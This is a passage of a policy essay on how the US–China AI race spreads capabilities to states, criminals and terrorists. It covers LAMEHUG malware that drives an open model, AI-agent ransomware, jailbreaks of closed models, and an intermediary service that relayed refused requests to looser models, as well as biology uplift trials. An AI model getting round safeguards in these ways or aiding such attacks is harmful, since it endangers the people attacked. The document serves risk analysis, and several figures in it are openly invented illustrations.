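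These sales began well before the present race over language models, and the data do not show that rivalry with Washington drove them. Chinese companies had a large home market for the product and foreign customers willing to pay. On this evidence, governments do use exported AI for repression, but this is a poor example of harm caused by the race.

Unlike cameras, language models could help secret police read the messages they collect. Such forces have always been able to collect more than their officers could get through. The governments of Myanmar and Vietnam jail people for what they write online, and a model that answers questions in Burmese or Vietnamese can also sort intercepted messages in those languages. This is an inference from what the models can do, and there is no documented case of it. There is some demand for such help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*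 (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though the users may not have been governments.

The fourth premise, that defences do not offset the added threat, is easiest to accept when a state uses AI against its own people. A state hit by a foreign cyberattack has an agency whose job is to respond, but people targeted by their own state have to rely on encrypted messages, foreign pressure and sometimes their own courts.

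### State hackers

Most documented cases of state hackers using AI involve closed services, because the companies that run them can read the requests. Google found that UNC2970, a group linked to North Korea, used Google's Gemini model to gather intelligence on targets, according to Security Affairs. Iran's APT42 used generative AI to look for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The hackers could have done much of this with a search engine, though more slowly.

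Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more serious case from the spring of 2026, in which the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse known software flaws and check that attack code for them worked. Google does not name the model, but it was presumably Gemini, since Google could see the prompts. Its researchers judge that the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of attacks without AI.

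The clearest open-weight case is LAMEHUG, a piece of malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team found in July 2025. Security Affairs' *LameHug* and MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describe how it worked:

1. Ukrainian officials received an email from a hijacked account, with an attachment that looked like a ministry document.
2. Opening the attachment started the malware, which sent written descriptions of tasks to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model.
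3. The model turned the descriptions into computer commands.
4. The malware used them to survey the machine and steal data.

The Ukrainian team linked the attack to APT28, a Russian group, with moderate confidence. MITRE calls LAMEHUG the first known malware to build a language model into its workflow. The hackers used a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face could have closed their account, so the attack depended on a host much as the North Korean cases did. A later version that called a private server would not depend on an outside host.

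Google found signs of a language model in other Russia-linked malware aimed at Ukraine but did not say which model. The malware was hidden among harmless code written by AI, such as 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in one program.

Open-weight use is harder to detect, so finding one open-weight case and several closed ones does not show that hackers prefer closed models. Google can see what people type into Gemini but not what they run on a private machine in Pyongyang, and LAMEHUG, the open-weight case, became known only because investigators caught it. The cases do show that Iran and North Korea could get help without published weights. Google also reports that attackers use resellers and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to paid models, so banning an account often only delays them.

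In February 2026, Google said it had seen no state group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May, it reached a similar view about AI-assisted propaganda, whose users included Saudi Arabia. Both judgements predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so they are weak evidence about what a state can do with the open models of late 2026.

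### Regional wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether wars that do not pit great powers against each other matter much less for catastrophic risk than wars that do. They think the usual assumption of a large gap is poorly supported. One of their models treats escalation as a chain:

P = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

R_NGPC is the rate of smaller wars, R_inv the share of them in which great powers back opposite sides, R_esc the share of those that create pressure for a direct clash, and R_de the share of such crises that diplomats and commanders defuse. Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers in the formula, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If there are 20 smaller wars in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in 30 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of those create pressure for a direct clash, there are 0.6 dangerous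 crises. If diplomats and commanders defuse 95 per cent of such crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.03. If AI cut that share to 85 per cent, the expected number would triple to 0.09.

They see several ways AI could raise these terms. An autonomous weapon might hit a great power's forces by mistake. Faster decisions leave less time to call a rival, and faked video makes it harder to believe what the rival says. Cheap drones also make it cheaper for a new patron to replace an old one, as Russia replaced France in the Sahel. The new patron's promises are untested, which tempts neighbours to probe them.

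The obvious objection is that dozens of Cold War proxy wars led to no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high but the crisis management was good. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and someone had to check each one. Proxies can also limit a conflict, because a patron that can deny involvement need not escalate. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine for eight years, and the wider confrontation with NATO came after it sent in its own army. Kempkey and colleagues accept much of this and say they are confident only of the direction of the effect, which may be small.

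Researchers are most confident that regional wars speed up the development of military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last stage of flight. Russia, Iran, North Korea and China share lessons from these wars, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Very little of this depends on frontier language models, so a truce over publishing model weights would barely affect it.

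The paper's most speculative argument is that war leads weak governments to hand decisions to AI systems nobody can properly control, because officials are dead, absent or too slow. This argument depends on those governments having very capable systems. The paper assumes throughout that AI will spread and does not forecast when, so its arguments bear on what states would do with AI but cannot support the premise that the race spreads it faster.

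### What a state needs besides the model

Michael Horowitz, one of the political scientists behind the drone studies, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a country adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the armed forces must change their training, careers and habits. The money needed depends partly on whether the technology is sold commercially or used only by armed forces. Organisational change is easier for forces that define their purpose broadly, spend on experiments and are not too old and set in their ways. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while younger groups did. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and decades of practice, and few navies mastered them.

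Published weights cut the first cost sharply but do not change the second. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, also list physical needs, including accelerator chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. In their model, a causal diagram without data, growth stalls when any of these runs short, and each takes a different amount of time to add. A country can import chips in months, but training engineers takes years.

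The needs differ by use:

| Use | Equipment | Data | People and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading intercepted messages | A few dozen chips and access to the phone network | The messages, and a model that knows the language | Officers who act on the results |
| Hacking | Enough chips to run a strong model, or a host that asks no questions | Software to study and details of the victims | Trained hackers and a way to hide |
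| AI-guided drones | Factories, electronics, small onboard computers | Combat footage | Units that practise and adapt under fire |

A police state needs less beyond AI itself for surveillance than for other misuses, because it already owns the network and employs the officers. Combat experience is the hardest thing to get from a downloaded model, and Kempkey and colleagues stress that fighters gain it in war zones.

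### Two invented states

Suppose a rich partner of the United States has 4 million people and 50,000 imported chips, half owned by a state company and half run by American operators. It has good cameras, few AI engineers and no hacking unit. Suppose also that a poor state under sanctions has 20 million people, 20 smuggled H100s, 300 trained hackers and a large security police, and has downloaded the strongest open-weight models.

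If each resident spends 20 minutes a day on the phone and a minute of speech is 200 tokens, each resident's calls come to 4,000 tokens a day. If a chip running a model of SEA-LION's size can process 2,000 tokens a second, it can cover the calls of about 43,000 people a day. An officer listening for eight hours can cover 24 people, so one chip can monitor as many people as 1,800 officers.

The rich state could therefore monitor every resident's calls with 93 chips, under 0.2 per cent of its stock. This would once have taken 167,000 listeners, more than it could have hired. Limits on its chip imports would not prevent this monitoring. It could also repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in under five days on its own 25,000 chips, if it could find people who know how. It has gained little hacking ability because it has nobody to direct the model. Washington keeps some leverage over it through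 the American operators and future deliveries. Its data centres are also large, fixed targets, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has aimed drones at data centres.

The poor state could monitor the calls of about 860,000 people, 4 per cent of its population, which is more than enough to follow known critics and their families. But a model as large as Kimi K3 would fill all 20 chips, so the police and the hackers would have to take turns using them. The hackers would gain the most, because they already know how to choose victims and hide their tracks. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks from published Firefox fixes for about $1,000 each, and the hackers could use such attacks before people install the fixes. Foreign pressure would do little to stop them, because a country already under sanctions has little trade left to lose.

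The race affects the rich state through American export deals, which determine how many chips it gets and may have delayed them. The poor state gets published model weights, mostly from China, and the evidence about the lag suggests they arrive perhaps a few months sooner than they would without the race.

### Safer, freer or facing a better-armed neighbour

New suppliers can help smaller states because a government with a choice can refuse bad terms. Jordan and Saudi Arabia chose Chinese drones, and Singapore chose among AI models at almost no cost. Cheap AI may also help a small country defend itself. Kempkey and colleagues note that drones and dense sensors have made massed tank attacks in Ukraine ruinously expensive, which would favour the defender.

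But suppliers sell to the neighbours too, and a published model is available on both sides of a border on the same day. The advantage then goes to the side that can adopt the technology faster, which under Horowitz's theory is the one with money for experiments and a flexible army. That may not be the side that feels threatened. According to a RAND assessment that Kempkey and colleagues cite, cheap uncrewed weapons are likely to favour countries that can mass-produce them. That could help Turkey or Iran against their neighbours, while a country without factories would depend on parts suppliers instead of arms suppliers.

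The military benefit of AI looks most solid for a state like Ukraine, which has an organised army, its own drone industry and a larger enemy that attacks by land. It is doubtful for a poor country next to an industrial one. Independence from foreign suppliers benefits the government, but may harm the people it governs. Kempkey and colleagues cite Jessica Weeks's finding that regimes built around one man are more likely to start military disputes, and add that AI surveillance can help such regimes survive. If so, a dictator's surveillance systems could endanger neighbouring states by keeping him in power, in addition to the threat from his drones.

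## Criminals and terrorists: how much AI helps them

A ransomware gang or terrorist cell has to find its own servers, money and skilled people, usually in secret, so a downloaded model leaves it with more still to do than a police state. The argument's third premise is that some of these groups have the motive and the other means to turn a model into serious harm, and the fourth is that defenders do not offset what the groups gain from AI. The public evidence on both premises is fairly good for hacking but thin for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could do far more damage.

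### Choosing the comparison

How much an AI model helps criminals and terrorists depends on what they could use instead. Suppose that out of 100 beginners attempting a harmful task, 1 would succeed with no help, 5 with the internet, 8 with a closed model that refuses some of their requests, and 9 with a published model that refuses nothing. With these invented numbers, beginners using the published model are 9 times as likely to succeed as those with no help, 1.8 times as likely as those using the internet, and about 1.1 times as likely as those using the closed model.

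Only the last comparison isolates the effect of publishing weights. The comparison with the internet measures what AI of any kind adds, including American models that only their developers can copy. The comparison with nothing mostly measures the help that comes from what other people have already written.

Comparing a published model with closed models can understate its value to a criminal, because nobody else sees what he types into a private copy, though it overstates the value to someone without the hardware to run one.

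### What a downloaded model changes

To cause harm, a person must want to, have the ability and other means such as money and equipment, and not be stopped by a defender. An AI model affects some of these factors much more than others.

| Part of the harm | Criminal hacking | Biological attack | What a downloaded model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, which is common | Mass killing, which is very rare | Little directly |
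| Ability | Finding flaws, writing code and convincing messages | Knowledge, planning and skilled handwork | A lot for hacking, and more of the knowledge than the handwork for biology |
| Other means | Servers, stolen passwords, ways to move money | A laboratory, materials, and months without attracting notice | Very little |
| Defender's response | Updates, backups, police work | Disease monitoring, vaccines, treatment | Gives defenders the same tool, but hides the attacker from the model's developer |

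A model does not make people want to steal, but it can change which thefts pay. On average, a criminal gains from an attack if

p × R > C

where p is the chance that the attack works, R is the payment if it does, and C is the cost of trying. If p is 5 per cent and C is $5,000 (both invented), only victims who would pay more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If AI does most of the work and C falls to $500, the threshold falls to $10,000, which takes in many small schools and clinics. To restore the old threshold, defenders would have to cut the attacker's success rate tenfold, to 0.5 per cent.

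### Crimes that used AI

Some of the best-documented cases involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, stealing data and demanding ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that it believed had Chinese state backing. The group got into a few of its targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude's safeguards did not stop either operation at the outset, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. But it did allow Anthropic to read the requests and ban the accounts.

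Anthropic's next big account of misuse, in September 2026, went further. It claimed that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals (Scripps News, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic sees only its own customers, and its evidence concerns help from a closed model.

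Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes a ransomware attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated. A person at a keyboard carried out some parts of the attack, and an AI agent carried out others, choosing each step after reading the result of the last. Bitdefender had not investigated an attack that combined the two before. The case is good evidence that AI agents have reached ordinary ransomware, and the victims were the kind of organisation that would be more exposed if attacks became cheaper.

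The evidence on open-weight models is broader but less exact. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. That count does not separate criminals from spies, and Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) describes state-affiliated groups that more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI.

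Hackers sometimes hide instructions for malware in blockchain records, where defenders cannot easily delete them. Such cases rose from an average of two a day before powerful Chinese open models appeared in mid-2025 to 11 a day afterwards, a 440 per cent increase, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis (Haldane, *Open-source AI fuels 440% surge in hackers using blockchains in attacks*). The timing is consistent with open models causing the rise, but closed models also got better at programming over the same period and could explain it too. State-backed groups now account for most of the cases, and Chainalysis cannot tell how many of the attacks succeeded or what they cost the victims.

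These accounts all show that criminals or spies used AI, but none measures how much it helped them, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without it. The accounts probably also undercount the use of private copies of AI models, as the records of state hacking do.

### Laboratory tests and refusals

Laboratory tests can show what a model can do and which requests it refuses, but not how criminals have used it. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

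CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws but stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. Publicly available tricks for getting past refusals often made its answers less detailed.

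The difference between the two evaluations comes partly from the tasks. Much hacking work looks the same whoever asks for it, and a model that screens requests by their stated purpose will help with most of it.

Later open models behaved similarly. Kimi K3 helped with offensive work "without pushback" in the joint British and American test, according to Forkast. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It finished 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra finished 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the older model was strongest on short technical tasks, which are only part of a real attack.

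CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse a model, because it tested only prompting and not retrained copies. Refusals in an open-weight model mainly stop casual users. Users can also bypass the safeguards of closed models. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways past those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request, according to The Next Web. But the developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses for every user at once.

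### Whether defenders keep up

The best example of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. Closed models had blocked the work, so Hugging Face used open ones, including GLM-5.2, which had refused nothing in SaferAI's test. SaferAI counts a model's willingness to handle attack code as a danger, but Hugging Face needed it for the investigation.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter quoted by CBS News that if attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Some signatories sell the computing power that open models run on. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. But the technical claim has some independent support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and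 Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws in code, at roughly half the running cost.

Small defenders are at a disadvantage even when they have the same access to AI as attackers. A school in the 3AM case may have one technician, who has to keep the timetable software running and cannot install every update on the day it appears. The school benefits if its software suppliers use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but after a fix is released, the school remains exposed until the technician installs it. Epoch's Firefox test suggests that this period has become more dangerous.

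Developers can give defenders a head start. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3 running safety tests with vetted security companies and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks may be enough for a large supplier to write a fix, but few hospitals would have installed it by then.

Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with weaker offensive and better defensive skills, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. These moves followed Beijing's proposal to ban exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure. It is unknown how well the reduction in offensive skills will last once other people can retrain the weights. GLM-5.3 and the original K3 remain available to download.

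Cryptocurrency companies offer a rough measure of the balance between attackers and defenders, because they keep money in software and so attract able thieves. Successful hacks of these companies rose by about 150 per cent to 207 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the analysis company TRM Labs that Haldane cites. Defenders were doing worse, but the count does not show how many of the thieves used AI, let alone an open model. The fourth premise therefore looks likely for small organisations in the short run, while the evidence for large technology companies is mixed.

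### Beginners in a laboratory

Hacking takes place entirely on computers, where AI can do the work itself. A biological attack also requires someone to do physical laboratory work. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with that work is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned half to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other half to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory without human guidance. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus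 from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether people finished all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks. Their clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Four of the tasks were also divided into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps a larger share of the AI group got at least that far.

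Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore plausibly reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it.

The trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Its designers expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the observed success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the central tasks. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect, since a fivefold gain on typical tasks would lie far outside the interval.

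Participants' records help explain the modest gain. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and over the eight weeks the group became less convinced that the models were helping.

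The trial was easier in some ways than a terrorist's work would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one project. But the trial probably understated what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. People can now download GLM-5.2, which CAISI matched to a closed model released four months after the trial ended, though that judgement covered general ability and not laboratory help.

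Results from computer-based tests look much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet also took four of the sets, and beginners with AI outscored them on three.

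The two studies are consistent if AI helps more with knowledge than with hands-on skill. In the paper-based study, the models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. Better training for users and better software could therefore increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

### Published models and biological risk

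Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate the most harm a skilled person could do by misusing them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private versions of the larger model to answer every request and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, a combination nearly all criminals lack.

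On average, the altered versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, they were generally slightly stronger than the other open models tested, but they were worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability that anyone could already download.

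OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its researchers published reasons to doubt their result. They had not given the competing open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack. The hacking result is also out of date, because GLM-5.3 could build full exploits a year later.

Comparing new models with those already public creates a more lasting difficulty. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little to the last, could still take open models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. If ten releases in a row each raised an attacker's chances by 10 per cent, the chances would end up 2.6 times as high.

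The race can affect biological risk without anyone deciding to be reckless, because one country's releases can make the other's easier to justify. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and it lists the results among its reasons for publishing the model. This suggests that earlier Chinese releases made the American one easier to justify, though it does not show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept the model closed. A Chinese developer can now cite gpt-oss to justify its own release.

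### Trained scientists

Trained scientists may be a greater worry than beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI would be more useful to a scientist than to a novice, because someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm, since the same work can lead to vaccines.

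Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern, Scripps News reported. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many biologists use Claude for ordinary work. At least one of the five cases may involve a state, because the proposal had links to a military research institute.

The cases show both the value and the limits of a closed model's safeguards. In one, Anthropic's filters kept a researcher from its more capable models, so he or she used weaker ones. In another, the customer reached Claude through an intermediary service that passed refused requests on to models with looser safeguards (Singh 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). Anthropic shut down that route, but the operator came back under new identities. One company's refusal does less to prevent misuse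 when users can turn to another good model, and a strong open-weight model will always be available to them.

### Terrorists

Well-known cases of violent attackers using AI involve individuals and ordinary explosives. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a truck outside a hotel there had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI said its answers contained information already public on the internet. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which the FBI called an act of terrorism. Investigators said he had looked up explosives with an AI chat program. Both men were American, so neither was a third party to the race. AI's help in both cases should be compared with what a search engine would have provided, and it is doubtful that AI made either attack possible.

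Mass killing takes far more than information. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its earlier attempts to use biological agents failed. Advice that corrected its mistakes might have helped the sect a great deal, because the sect already had the motive and most of the other means.

Few groups have ever been in that position. The third premise is therefore plainly true of criminal hackers, who are numerous and already have what they need, but for biological terrorism it depends on a handful of groups, some of which may not exist yet. The average gain of a Boston undergraduate is weak evidence of how much AI would help those groups.

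### Rare disasters and everyday crime

Harm from criminals and harm from terrorists need separate estimates because people can count only the first. Suppose that criminals of some type succeed 10,000 times a year, that terrorists succeed with a biological attack once in 50 years on average (0.02 times a year), and that AI multiplies both rates by 1.4. The multiplier comes from the trial's estimate for a single laboratory task, and the other figures are invented.

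The crimes rise to 14,000 a year, which police and insurers would notice within months. The biological attacks rise to 0.028 a year. If attacks occur independently at rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t years is

P = e^(−λt)

The chance of five quiet years is 90.5 per cent without AI and 86.9 per cent with it, so such a period would be almost no evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

The expected harm could still be large. If each biological attack killed a million people, the extra 0.008 attacks a year would mean an average of 8,000 more deaths a year. Replacing the 1.4 multiplier with the ends of the trial's interval gives a range from 5,200 fewer deaths a year to 32,400 more. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that a multiplier that sounds modest can matter a great deal when each attack does enough harm, and that the present evidence does little to narrow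 down the multiplier's size.

Researchers can estimate everyday crime by counting incidents and comparing places or periods with different access to AI. For rare attacks, they have to estimate separately how many groups want to carry one out, how many have the means, how much AI would help them, and how often defenders would catch them in time. A government that misjudges the risk of fraud can correct its mistake, because the losses come in small amounts and appear in crime figures. But the first clear sign that it had misjudged the biological risk of a model with published weights might be an attack, and nobody could recall the weights.

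## What restraint by both powers would have prevented

The race is responsible only for the spread that the United States and China could have avoided. To estimate that part, suppose one had offered to hold back if the other did the same, and the other might have agreed. Some of the AI that spread would then have stayed private or arrived later, but a good deal would have spread anyway.

### What a deal could have covered

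The obvious deal would have been for both governments to bar their companies from publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of ability, while still allowing them to publish weaker ones. China would have given up more, because its developers make most of the strongest open models. The ban would also have had to bind companies with commercial reasons to publish, such as Alibaba.

Less export promotion would probably have done much less to prevent misuse, because a hostile group needs only a few dozen chips to run a published model. A truce might even have sent more chips abroad, since Washington limits sales to countries like Malaysia largely out of fear that the chips will reach China. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The discussion did not cover chip controls, according to *The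 US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing would presumably have wanted looser chip controls in any larger bargain.

The two powers could also have slowed the training of frontier models, which would have delayed every later copy. They were less ready to discuss this than any other limit. In May 2026 Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

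Much of this spread would have continued under any of these limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have kept selling closed models around the world, and North Korean hackers would have kept signing up for them. Mistral would have kept publishing models from Paris, and researchers would have kept making models cheaper to train and run.

Theft would have continued too. A US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies, though part of the conviction was overturned in August. In October the State Department sanctioned an AI company he had founded in Shanghai, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. Beijing replied that Chinese progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. A deal on publication could still have stopped a company from publishing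 a model built with stolen secrets.

### An estimate of the avoidable spread

The expected amount of avoidable spread is

A = p × f × D

where p is the chance that the rival would have reciprocated, f is the share of the time brought forward that restraint would have removed, and D is that time. All the numbers here are invented. Take D = 11 months, from the earlier example in which the race sped up the frontier by six months and shortened the lag by five. If p is 0.4 and f is 0.5, then A is 2.2 months. That is an average of two outcomes: a 40 per cent chance of saving 5.5 months and a 60 per cent chance of saving nothing.

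| Share that restraint removes (f) | Months saved if the rival agrees | Expected months saved at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 11 | 4.4 |

A deal would save about 13 days on average for each tenth of the race's effect it removed. Removing the whole effect would save only 4.4 months on average, because the rival would refuse the deal more often than not.

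For a deal on publication alone, the value of f depends mostly on who else publishes. Such a deal leaves the frontier's speed unchanged, so it can only lengthen the lag. Call the lag without a race L₀, the lag with a race L₁, and the lag of the best developer outside the deal N. The months saved are then

min(L₀, N) − L₁

In the example, L₀ is 10 months and L₁ is 5. If nobody outside the two countries could publish anything comparable within 10 months, the deal saves 5 months and f is 5/11, or 0.45. If a French company could match the frontier after 8 months, the deal saves 3 months, f falls to 0.27, and the expected saving at p = 0.4 is 1.2 months.

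The formula treats p and f as separate, but a bolder proposal is harder to accept. A narrow ban on publishing models that can build working cyberattacks might have p = 0.7 and f = 0.2, which saves 1.5 months on average. A sweeping deal that also slowed frontier training might have f = 0.9 but p = 0.1, which saves 1 month. On these numbers, the deal in the middle saves the most, at 2.2 months.

Nobody can observe p, since neither government made the other such an offer, but the limited evidence suggests it was low before 2026. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the two governments held one official AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for two years. The delegations in Geneva were also mismatched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an American team of technical experts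 facing a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign-policy officials.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet bent on superintelligence. This suggests a higher p for a slower frontier, because Beijing would be giving up a race it was not fully running. It is weak evidence of whether Beijing would have stopped Chinese companies from publishing, which wins China users and influence abroad.

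### Restraint by one side alone

If one country stops publishing models, third parties download the other country's. By Raschka's measure, third parties would have had the same best model in early December 2026 if only American companies had stopped, and would have been set back about three months if only Chinese companies had.

The positions are reversed for the pace of frontier AI, which American companies set. An American slowdown would delay everyone until Chinese companies caught up, while a Chinese slowdown would have little effect on that pace. Each country would therefore have to give up what it does better, which makes a trade conceivable but hard for both sides to accept.

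Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that a country can reasonably keep safety rules even if its rival has none, and that governments that drop such rules to move faster gain only a temporary lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. In his view, a race without rules gives rivals the same dangerous abilities and gives small groups access to the means to make biological weapons.

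Abiri's evidence also shows why some kinds of restraint fail when only one country practices them. If abilities spread in months, they spread from whichever country still publishes. He mostly defends other kinds of rules, such as checks on orders for genetic sequences, safety evaluations of models and legal liability for developers. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used, so a country benefits from that rule even if its rival doesn't adopt it. A country gains much less from withholding model weights unless its rival withholds them too.

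### Racing first and negotiating later

Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the Chinese were willing to talk about AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same talks would happen if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. On this view, a country should race to gain a lead before it negotiates.

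A later deal can still limit data centres that nobody has built or models that remain private, but it cannot limit weights that are already published. If open models are on course to gain some hacking ability in month 23, a deal can hold it back only if it is signed before then. If a new dangerous ability reached open models every six months, two years of racing before a deal would put four abilities beyond its control. The nuclear suppliers also organised late, but they could still refuse to sell the next plant.

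When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, its developer has reason to delay publishing it, because a withheld model can still be released later but a published one cannot be taken back.

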